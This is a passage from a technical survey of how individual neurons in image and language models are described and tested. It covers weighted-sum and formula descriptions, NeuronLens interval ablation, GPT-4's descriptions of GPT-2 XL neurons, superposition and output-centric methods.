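|---|---|---|---|
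| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| INVERT, one attribute | 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Weighted sum, labels, one attribute | 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP, one attribute | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Mu and Andreas's formulas | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| INVERT formulas | 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Formulas for five intervals | 15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Weighted sum, labels | 4.4 and 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
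| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 4.7 and 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Weighted sums score best, but the comparison puts the older formulas at a disadvantage. These formulas use Broden's vocabulary, and *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, suggests that they did poorly because Broden lacks the animal species that ImageNet neurons respond to. They also need activation maps, and in the ViT-B/16 layer each neuron has only one relevant activation per image. The study doesn't test La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary formulas, which would make a fairer comparison.

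INVERT is also a fairer comparison, because both it and the label version of the weighted sum use class labels. With one attribute each, the two are about equal on ResNet-50. With several, the weighted sum scores 0.29 and INVERT 0.23, though the weighted sum uses more attributes. So on this network, much of the weighted sum's lead over Mu and Andreas's formulas seems to come from the vocabulary. On ViT-B/16, the weighted sum is clearly better even with one attribute.

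The SigLIP version may also benefit from a simulator of the same family. With a simulator from the older CLIP family, it still had the highest score, but its correlation on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.19 to 0.17.

The ablation scores are much lower. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version averaged 0.073, the label version 0.043 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. Even with the best descriptions, the simulated activations disturb the network about 93 percent as much as a constant would. Oikarinen and Weng think a large part of the problem is that many neurons have no simple description, in which case changing the form of the description can't solve it.

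*Beyond Top Activations* also replaced the simulator with people. To keep the cost down, each description had only one attribute. For 100 neurons in each network, paid raters marked which of 180 images, drawn from the whole range of activations, showed that attribute. Three raters judged each image. When the researchers combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimates, the weighted sum's attribute had a correlation of 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.25 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect.

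However, these estimates came from the same SigLIP model that had helped choose the weighted sum's attributes. Without them, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.10 and 0.09 for CLIP-Dissect. The weighted sum still came first, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the human ratings alone don't establish that it is better.

### The same neuron as a sum and as formulas

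A made-up neuron, loosely based on neuron 136, helps to compare the two forms. Its activation depends on whether a photograph shows a dog and whether it shows skis.

| Photograph | Activation | Weighted sum: 0.3 + 1.0 · dog + 2.5 · skis | Interval and its formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 to 1: NOT dog AND NOT skis |
| Dog only | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 to 2: dog AND NOT skis |
| Skis only | 2.8 | 2.8 | Above 2: skis |
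| Dog and skis | 3.8 | 3.8 | Above 2: skis |

Both descriptions are correct, but the sum is shorter and more precise. It shows that skis raise the activation two and a half times as much as a dog does, and it predicts that a dog next to skis raises the activation further. The formula for the top interval omits the dog because skis alone are enough to reach that interval.

The formulas are better than the sum for reasoning from an activation back to the image. In the formulas, an activation between 1 and 2 means a dog without skis. The sum could also predict 1.3 for a blurry picture in which SigLIP gives a probability of 0.4 for skis and near 0 for a dog.

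Now suppose that the dog and the skis cancel each other out, so that photographs with both have an activation of 0.3 instead of 3.8. The formulas can express this. The lowest interval becomes "(dog AND skis) OR (NOT dog AND NOT skis)", and the top one becomes "skis AND NOT dog". If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the best-fitting sum is

1.175 − 0.75 · dog + 0.75 · skis

The sum predicts 0.425 for a dog alone and 1.175 for a photograph with neither, although the real activation is one point higher for the dog. In a sum, an attribute always adds the same amount, whatever else is in the picture. In practice, photographs with both attributes would probably be rare, and the sum would be wrong mainly for those.

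Neither method is good at finding what suppresses a neuron. Oikarinen and Weng's search starts with the highest weights, so an attribute with a negative weight is unlikely to enter the description. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues point out in *What is Missing?* (2026) that ReLU also makes an attribute that strongly suppresses a neuron look the same as one that merely fails to activate it.

An AND NOT in a formula only means that the attribute and the interval seldom overlap in the probing dataset. Hesse and colleagues tested whether such attributes actually suppress neurons. They took the 100 images with the highest activation for each neuron, pasted a small patch into a corner and recorded the average activation. In VGG19, another image network, random patches lowered it from 2.98 to 2.68. For neurons whose formula from Mu and Andreas's method contained a NOT, the average was 2.51 with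 patches showing the excluded attribute and 2.53 with random ones. Patches chosen to produce the lowest activations brought it down to 0.94. Suppression can therefore be strong, but a NOT in the formula doesn't reliably identify it.

### The case for describing only high activations

Ji, Hu and colleagues take the opposite view in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They argue that descriptions of low activations tend to be ambiguous. They also argue that some neurons have no clear function even at their highest activations, which barely stand out from their usual ones, so describing these neurons could attribute meaning to noise. Finally, they argue that any label found on a probing dataset is only a hypothesis and needs testing on new images.

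The method first divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median. A neuron with a high ratio responds strongly to a few images and weakly to most. The method keeps neurons with a ratio above 10 and takes the 20 highest-activating images for each, cropped to the most active region. It then groups similar crops, so that a neuron can have several meanings, and uses CLIP to choose two labels for each group.

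The test uses an image generator to make new pictures from each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that bring the neuron into the top 1 percent of its activations on the probing dataset. One neuron in a ResNet-18 received the labels "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Both seemed to fit its top images, but the activation rate was 98 percent for the first and only 26 percent for the second.

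This test is stricter than the 80 percent rule for the concept induction labels, which counted any activation above zero, because the label has to bring the neuron into a high interval much like the one the label came from. On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect and 45 percent for Network Dissection. On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, it was 84 percent, compared with 57 percent for CLIP-Dissect.

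Part of this lead comes from how Ji and colleagues calculate the average. They discard every label whose activation rate is below the initial average, then average the rest. If four labels had rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, this would raise the average from 50 to 70 percent without improving any label. Without this verification step, their method reached 73 percent on ResNet-50, so the step accounts for nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect. Discarding bad labels is useful, but the paper doesn't report how many labels or neurons are left.

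The results also depend on the image generator. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the activation rate was 75 percent, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views. A label can therefore fail because the generator depicts the attribute badly, or pass too easily because the generated example is unusually clear.

Even a rate of 100 percent wouldn't rule out other things that activate the neuron. The label "ski" might pass for neuron 136 without revealing that dogs also activate it. According to Oikarinen and Weng's figures, the top 1 percent of images account for between 2 and 14 percent of a neuron's effect in the last block of ResNet-50.

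Ji and colleagues looked at how some neurons affect the output. Neuron 39 of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to cats' eyes, and removing it lowered accuracy mainly for cats and their relatives. This fits the neuron's label, but removing a whole neuron doesn't show which of its activations the network needed to recognise cats.

Generated pictures could also test the specific predictions that follow from Oikarinen and Weng's descriptions of lower activations. For neuron 136, pictures of dogs without snow should produce activations above the neuron's average but below those for skiing. If they didn't, dogs might appear in its lower intervals only because ImageNet contains so many of them.

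## Language models: changing a neuron only within one attribute's interval

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that each class of text gives a language model's neuron a roughly bell-shaped distribution of activations, and that the means often differ between classes. For example, sports stories tend to produce activations around one value and business stories around another. They then changed a neuron only when its activation was in the interval typical of one class. Such an interval can lie anywhere in the neuron's range. This is useful because *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found, for images, that the highest activations account for only a small share of a neuron's effect.

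The main experiments use BERT and GPT-2, both fine-tuned for each classification task, and Llama-3.2-3B, prompted with a few examples. The texts are film reviews (positive or negative), short messages each expressing one of six emotions, AG News stories on four topics, and DBPedia-14 encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. Each neuron has one activation per text, recorded in the penultimate layer just before the model gives its answer.

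Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for one component of the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next. In research on language models, the word usually means a unit inside a layer's feed-forward network, after the activation function, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). An activation function acts on each unit separately, which is a reason to examine units one by one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without this function, one can convert the same numbers to another coordinate system in which single positions no longer have the same meaning. The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to an image network would therefore be a useful control here. If rotated components worked equally well, the intervals would describe the layer as a whole but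 not its individual neurons.

### Bell-shaped distributions that often overlap

Haider and colleagues tested whether each neuron's activations roughly follow a normal distribution. For GPT-2, the average skewness (a measure of lopsidedness, 0 for a normal distribution) was within 0.01 of zero on every dataset. The average kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are, 3 for a normal distribution) was between 3.0 and 3.9. Between 94 and 100 percent of neurons passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, in which the share of activations below any given value could differ from the normal share by up to 10 percentage points.

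These tests are lenient, because opposite skews cancel out in an average and an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means three standard deviations apart would pass the last test with a difference of only 6 points. But such a mixture would have a kurtosis of about 2, so neurons with two humps can't be typical, and "roughly bell-shaped" seems a fair description.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), the neurons that seem to respond to a single attribute have very lopsided distributions, with activations that are usually negative but occasionally very positive. The other neurons have a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a bell curve, so a bell shape doesn't suggest that a neuron is dedicated to anything. The distance between the classes is therefore more informative than the shape.

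Haider and colleagues call the overlap between classes "minimal" in the abstract of the 2026 journal version, but their figures don't support this for GPT-2 and Llama. In each cell, the first percentage is the share of comparisons between two classes with an overlap below 25 percent, and the second is the share with one above 75 percent.

| Model | DBPedia-14 | AG News | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
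| BERT | 86%, 4% | 52%, 13% | 56%, 12% |
| GPT-2 | 67%, 9% | 23%, 24% | 22%, 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27%, 24% | 18%, 28% | 4%, 42% |

Individual neurons also differ in how well their activations separate topics. Neurons 480 and 675 of GPT-2 are both in the top 5 percent for every AG News topic by average activation size. The topics' activation distributions are partly separate for neuron 480 but overlap almost completely for neuron 675, so no interval of neuron 675 could isolate a topic.

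Texts within one interval can still differ in topic. For neuron 1525 of Llama, the examples near the middle of the "science and technology" interval are about microprocessors. Those near the upper end are about companies' internet and phone services, and a language model used to classify the examples labelled them "business". Its labels are not always convincing, though. At the lower end of another neuron's interval, it labelled stories about the London Stock Exchange and Halliburton's share price "world/sports".

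### NeuronLens

The method, called NeuronLens, has four steps for each class:

1. Run training texts of the class through the model and record the activations.
2. Rank the neurons by their average absolute activation for the class and select the top 30 or 50 percent.
3. For each selected neuron, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these activations. The interval runs from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ.
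4. When the model processes a new text of any class, set each selected neuron to zero if its activation is in the interval. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

If a class's activations are normally distributed, the interval contains 98.76 percent of them for every neuron, even one unrelated to the class. How well the neuron separates the classes affects only how many texts from other classes also fall inside the interval.

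The next table compares this method with setting the same neurons to zero on every text. It shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when half of GPT-2's neurons and 30 percent of Llama's are selected.

| Model and dataset | Targeted class: whole neuron | Targeted class: interval only | Other classes: whole neuron | Other classes: interval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
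| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |

The targeted class loses about the same accuracy with either method, as expected when the interval contains nearly all of its activations. The other classes lose less accuracy when the change is limited to the interval, except in BERT, where they lose none with either method. For GPT-2 on DBPedia-14, using the interval prevents about nine tenths of the other classes' loss. For Llama on the same dataset, it prevents a larger absolute loss, 25 points, but the model still classifies only a third of the other classes' texts correctly.

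The model's confidence, the probability it gives to the correct class, is an exception. Haider and colleagues targeted AG News's science and technology class in GPT-2. Confidence in the other classes fell by 51 points when they changed neurons only within the interval, and by 4 when they changed whole neurons. One possible reason is that changing some neurons and not others produces combinations of activations that the final layer handles badly.

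They measured general language performance with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. In one experiment on Llama and AG News, they replaced activations with the neuron's average on Wikipedia text instead of with zero. Perplexity rose by 21 to 23 when they replaced every activation, but by less than 0.5 when they replaced only those in the interval. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by at most two percentage points with either method.

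Perplexity may rise only slightly in part because the intervention seldom takes effect on ordinary text. The intervals are based on activations when the model is about to name a class, and activations at other moments may mostly fall outside them. One could test this by changing the same neurons equally often but at random moments. If perplexity rose just as little, the position of the interval would not explain the small rise.

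### When another class falls inside the interval

Suppose a neuron's activations for sports stories are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the sports interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5. Its activations for business stories are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their mean is 5, the interval's upper bound is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so about 93 percent of business stories fall inside the sports interval. If their mean is 8, the upper bound is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and only about 7 percent fall inside.

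In general, the share of the second class inside the interval is

Φ(k − d) − Φ(−k − d)

where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations, k is the multiple that sets the interval's width, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The overlap in the second column is the area that lies under both curves.

| Distance between means (d) | Overlap of the distributions | Business stories inside, k = 2.5 | Business stories inside, k = 1 |
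|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.8% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 93.3% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 31.7% | 69.1% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Even when the mean activations for sports and business stories are two standard deviations apart, the standard interval for "sports" includes more than two thirds of the business stories. If all three other AG News topics were this far from sports and all four topics were equally common, the Jaccard index between the interval and "sports" would be 0.32. It would be 0.25 for a neuron whose activations had the same distribution for all four topics.

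A narrower interval includes fewer business stories but also excludes more sports stories, nearly a third of them at k = 1. When the two topics have the same mean activation, the interval includes equal shares of both at every width, so the method can't work.

It can also fail when the means are far apart. If the sports activations had a standard deviation of 2, their interval would run from −1 to 9. If the business activations had a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, almost all of them would fall inside that interval.

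Haider and colleagues varied k, the multiple that sets the interval's width, for GPT-2 on AG News. At k = 1.2, accuracy was 73 percent on the targeted class and 93 percent on the others. At k = 2.4, it was 61 percent and 93 percent. At k = 4.5, accuracy on the targeted class was nearly unchanged at 60 percent, but accuracy on the others fell to 88 percent. So a multiple of about 2.5 was a sensible choice for this model, though the overlaps in Llama are larger.

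The overlap probably explains much of the damage in Llama. Llama has 3,072 components per layer, so 30 percent is about 920. Even if the classes were two standard deviations apart in each of those 920, a typical text from another class would still have about 640 of them set to zero.

### The replacement value and the choice of neurons

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component of the hidden state. If business stories happen to have activations around zero, setting a sports neuron to zero makes the text look more like business. Haider and colleagues tried other replacements with Llama on DBPedia-14. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, as a plain average over the 14 classes. (The earlier table leaves out the most extreme classes.)

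| Replacement | Targeted class: whole neuron | Targeted class: interval only | Other classes: whole neuron | Other classes: interval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 98 | 98 | 90 | 66 |
| Average on Wikipedia text | 94 | 94 | 63 | 41 |
| A fixed fraction of the activation | 71 | 70 | 32 | 23 |

Changing a neuron only within the interval does less damage to the other classes than changing it everywhere, whichever replacement value is used. But replacing all of the neuron's activations with their average does about as little damage as setting only those in the interval to zero, so the replacement value matters about as much as restricting the change to the interval.

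The ranking of neurons is another weakness, because a neuron with an activation near 50 for every text would rank high for every class without distinguishing any of them. In GPT-2, the top 30 percent of neurons for positive and for negative film reviews overlap by more than 60 percent. Haider and colleagues take this overlap as evidence of polysemantic neurons, but neurons with large activations for all texts would also produce it.

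A later experiment targeted the words Llama was about to write, such as "he" or "they", and ranked neurons by how much their average activation differs between the attributes. Even when the whole neuron was changed, this ranking reduced the accuracy lost on other pronouns from 35 to 24 points and the rise in perplexity from 8.9 to 2.0, while the targeted pronouns lost 73 points instead of 79. With the new ranking, changing neurons only within the interval was clearly useful for "they". It lowered accuracy by 61 points for "they" and 9 for the other pronouns, whereas changing the whole neuron lowered it by 50 and 40.

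For at least some topics, the model's information seems easier to isolate as a pattern across neurons than as a separate interval in each. Activation steering adds one fixed direction to the entire hidden state. In Llama, steering against sports stories lowered accuracy by 98 points on those stories and by 1 point on other topics, whereas a version of NeuronLens that used all neurons and k = 1 lowered it by 98 and 34 points. Steering was also more selective for science and technology, but it barely affected world news. It raised perplexity somewhat more than NeuronLens did, by 0.9 to 1.4 compared with 0.6 to 0.7.

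### Selecting neurons by their overlap

A more direct solution is to choose only neurons whose distributions barely overlap. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does this for feed-forward neurons and seven languages. For each neuron, the method calculates the overlap between every pair of languages, divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and keeps the neuron if the largest overlap between the groups is below a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold admits the 1 percent of neurons for which this overlap is smallest.

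The intervention replaces a selected neuron's activation with its average for the other languages. It applies to every input, so it doesn't test an interval by itself, but the neurons are much more selective. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by an average of 1.198 for the targeted language and 0.006 for the others. A control shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, and the loss rose by 0.013 for both the targeted language and the others. The effect therefore depends on which neurons are changed, not just by how much. But languages are probably easier to separate than news topics, so the same procedure might find fewer suitable neurons for AG News.

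A method that counts only positive activations would miss many of the selected neurons. Between 63 and 72 percent of the neurons for English have a negative average activation on English text. Changing these neurons made the model switch from English to the intended language 75 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the English neurons with a positive average.

### What the class label leaves open

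A selective effect is good evidence that the model uses the activations in an interval. A matching formula alone can't establish this, and written descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL have mostly failed causal tests. But NeuronLens changes hundreds of neurons together, so its results don't show that any particular neuron's interval matters. Testing that would require changing one neuron at a time, and the effect might be too small to measure.

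A selective effect also doesn't show that the class label fully describes the interval. The researcher chooses the labels before looking at the neuron, and AG News has only four. A neuron that responds to match scores or to the style of one news agency could have a distinct activation distribution for sports stories, and changing it could harm performance on sports more than on the other topics. *CRANE* (2026), which also studies language neurons, appropriately calls its neurons selective but not exclusive, since its test requires only that masking them harm the target language more than others.

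Texts from outside the dataset could narrow down what an interval represents. If a neuron's activation falls outside its "sports" interval for interviews with athletes but inside it for election results, "reports of scores" would describe the interval better than "sports".

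## GPT-2 XL: neuron descriptions tested against behaviour

Haider and colleagues chose their class labels before they looked at any neuron. A description can be much more specific if a language model writes it after seeing the texts that activate the neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write such descriptions for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

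1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activations on ten excerpts from GPT-2's training data. Five of them contain some of the neuron's highest activations, and five are random.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Oikarinen and Weng later adapted this simulation test for images. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Huang and colleagues then tested whether the high-scoring descriptions were right.

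### Does the neuron activate for all and only the described inputs?

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8, which make up the top 0.6 percent. They read each description as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the text contains what the description names.

To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description and a sentence containing each one. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered whatever activated the neuron in a large body of text.

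The average precision was 0.64, so on average a neuron stayed inactive for about a third of the inputs that fit its description. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the inputs that activated a neuron didn't fit its description. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. For a single neuron, this F1 score would correspond to a Jaccard index of 0.39. Descriptions taken from other neurons had an F1 score of 0, so GPT-4's descriptions contained information about their neurons.

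GPT-4 mainly described the highest activations, but Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions against every activation above zero. This wider interval could make the recall look worse than it is, since some of the unexplained activations may be weak. It can't explain the low precision, though, because an input that doesn't raise the activation above zero can't raise it into a higher interval. Precision for the top interval would therefore be 0.64 or lower.

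A description can get a high GPT-4 score despite such errors because the score depends on so few excerpts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only for "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 percent, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about 2001. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the GPT-4 score and the F1 score was −0.1. All the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, which would weaken any correlation, but the score clearly doesn't help identify the most reliable of these descriptions.

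Some of the errors suggest a better description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, also activates for "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tends not to activate for days without "on". The formula "(day of the week OR internet platform) AND preceded by 'on'" would probably fit better. Another neuron has the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but activates about as strongly for "drastic" and "enormous", so it may respond to the size of a change in general. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions and found at least six cases like this, where the neuron also activates for the opposite of what is described. In most of the 100, the unexpected inputs had something in common with each other but were unrelated to the description.

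Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Formulas over labelled attributes avoid this vagueness, and Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, for the same reason.

### Does swapping activations change the answer?

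A description that fits imperfectly could still identify neurons that the model uses. To test this, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts, as in the earlier example with years. For locations, one prompt was "The capital of Canada is", and the swap succeeded if the model then named the capital of the other prompt's country.

The researchers tested six attributes (numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plural endings) with two tasks each. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, and GPT-2 XL had to solve every task perfectly before any swap. Within a layer, they swapped between 1 and 100 percent of the neurons, starting with those that GPT-4 had most confidently linked to the attribute. They compared these neurons with randomly chosen ones and with those whose activations best tracked the attribute on the test prompts.

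On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as random ones. They did better than random neurons only for numbers, where they were still far behind neurons chosen by their activations. Huang and colleagues chose the activation-based neurons using the test prompts, which gave that group an advantage. Its success still shows that some neurons carry these attributes and influence the answer, but GPT-4's descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

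No single neuron was enough to change an answer in any of the tasks. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked the attribute (about 1,280) accounted for 80 percent of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swapping activations worked only across several consecutive layers at once. Even a better description of one neuron would therefore not have passed this test. The swaps replaced activations of any size, unlike the interval interventions on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, so they don't show whether some intervals matter more than others.

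### More features than neurons

Superposition could explain both the low recall and the weak effect of single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three topics: football, tax and cooking. Neuron 1 activates for football and cooking, and neuron 2 for tax and cooking. The next layer can recover the topics with three ReLU neurons:

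- football = neuron 1 − neuron 2
- tax = neuron 2 − neuron 1
- cooking = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Football | Tax | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Football and tax | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This works as long as each text has only one topic. A text about a footballer's tax return gives the next layer the same kind of input as a recipe, so superposition is useful only if features rarely occur together.

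If the three topics are equally common, "football" describes neuron 1 with a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/2. The swap test also fails. If we give neuron 1 its tax activation on a football text, both neurons are at 0 and the next layer detects no topic. Changing football into tax requires swapping both neurons. A neuron can therefore help represent a topic even if swapping it alone fails.

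Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so each feature also registers at about 31 percent strength along the directions of its two neighbours. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so networks with more neurons have room for many more features.

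Whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in large language models is less certain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call it a hypothesis. They cite research in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own. The cause makes little difference to someone describing a neuron, since polysemanticity lowers recall either way.

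### Descriptions that hold for one dataset

A description can also fail because it fits only the texts that suggested it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 are about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they begin with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, they describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different description.

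Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people judge sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Both judges found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons, but for only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The judges also found a pattern for 82 percent of random directions, which are random mixtures of all the neurons. A clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most is therefore no evidence that the neuron functions as a unit in the network.

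This last result may not apply to GPT-2 XL's feed-forward neurons, because the BERT "neurons" are components of the hidden state, like those in the NeuronLens experiments.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the illusion arises partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify the source dataset of most sentences from their activations. Similar sentences also lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

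Activation intervals may explain part of the disagreement. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of a neuron's ten highest activations on one dataset with the range on another, and the two overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. The top sentences from Quora may therefore be in a different interval from the top sentences in novels. Stating the interval each description covers would make some descriptions compatible, but it wouldn't help when the same interval contains different patterns in different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets.

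A change of dataset may also have contributed to the errors in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 based its descriptions on the model's training data, while GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences for the precision test. OpenAI had warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### What the neuron does to the output

GPT-4's input showed what activated each neuron but not what effect the neuron then had. OpenAI notes in its summary that a neuron activating on full stops could make a capital letter more likely or help to count sentences. The description "full stops" would be correct in both cases, but it wouldn't predict the result of intervening on the neuron.

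Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe neurons by their effect on the model's output instead. Their VocabProj method multiplies the vector that a neuron adds to the hidden state by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. The tokens with the highest and lowest results are those the neuron most directly promotes and suppresses. TokenChange sets the neuron to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

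Descriptions of 2,560 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't, and the description passes if the neuron's average activation is higher on the first five. Descriptions based on activating texts passed for 86 percent of the neurons, compared with 71 percent for VocabProj and 74 percent for TokenChange. The test is easy, since even a random description should pass about half the time.

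In the output test, the model writes text while the researchers hold the neuron at a high activation. A second model then has to pick this text out from three sets, using only the description. The output-based descriptions did better on this test, and combining both kinds worked best. But for features in feed-forward layers, even the best methods succeeded only 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

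A description can combine the inputs that activate a feature with the outputs it promotes. One feature in their paper activates mainly in texts about business competition and promotes the word "war". Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to infer from either fact alone.

The output matters even more in recent models with gated neurons. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain that such a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and w, and computes

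activation = Swish(g · x) · (w · x)

where x is the vector it receives. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If g · x is 3 and w · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If w · x is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds its output vector to the hidden state in the first case and subtracts it in the second. A description of only the top interval would leave out an equally strong, opposite effect.

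One neuron in OLMo-7B, an open language model, makes "when" more likely if its activation is negative and less likely if it is positive. Another does the same for "again". Its positive activations often occur just before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it may help to rule out "again", a similar word. Someone who saw only those texts might describe it as a neuron for "meanwhile" and miss its effect on "again".

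Gerstner and Schütze also compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to strengthen the direction that activates them, while in the last layers they tend more to weaken it. So an accurate description of what activates a neuron doesn't show whether the neuron increases or reduces that attribute in the hidden state. This comparison uses only the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze leave ablation experiments to future work. They also chose their example neurons for being easy to interpret. GPT-2 XL has no gated neurons, so strong negative activations can't explain the failures that Huang and colleagues found, but they would affect a repeat of the study on Llama.

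### Several descriptions per neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses polysemantic neurons by allowing more than one description per neuron. A language model first lists everything that a neuron's highest-activating texts might have in common, then breaks this list into simple conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and each group, or "mode", gets its own description. The model then revises each description about five times, using the simulation score as feedback.

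The table gives the range across four layers of each model. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activations.

| Model | Modes per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

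Revising the descriptions raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. But the original and revised descriptions split the neurons into the same modes, so the gain doesn't show that splitting helps. The number of modes is also hard to interpret, because the first step deliberately keeps every plausible pattern. Running the procedure on random sets of texts would show how many modes it finds by chance.

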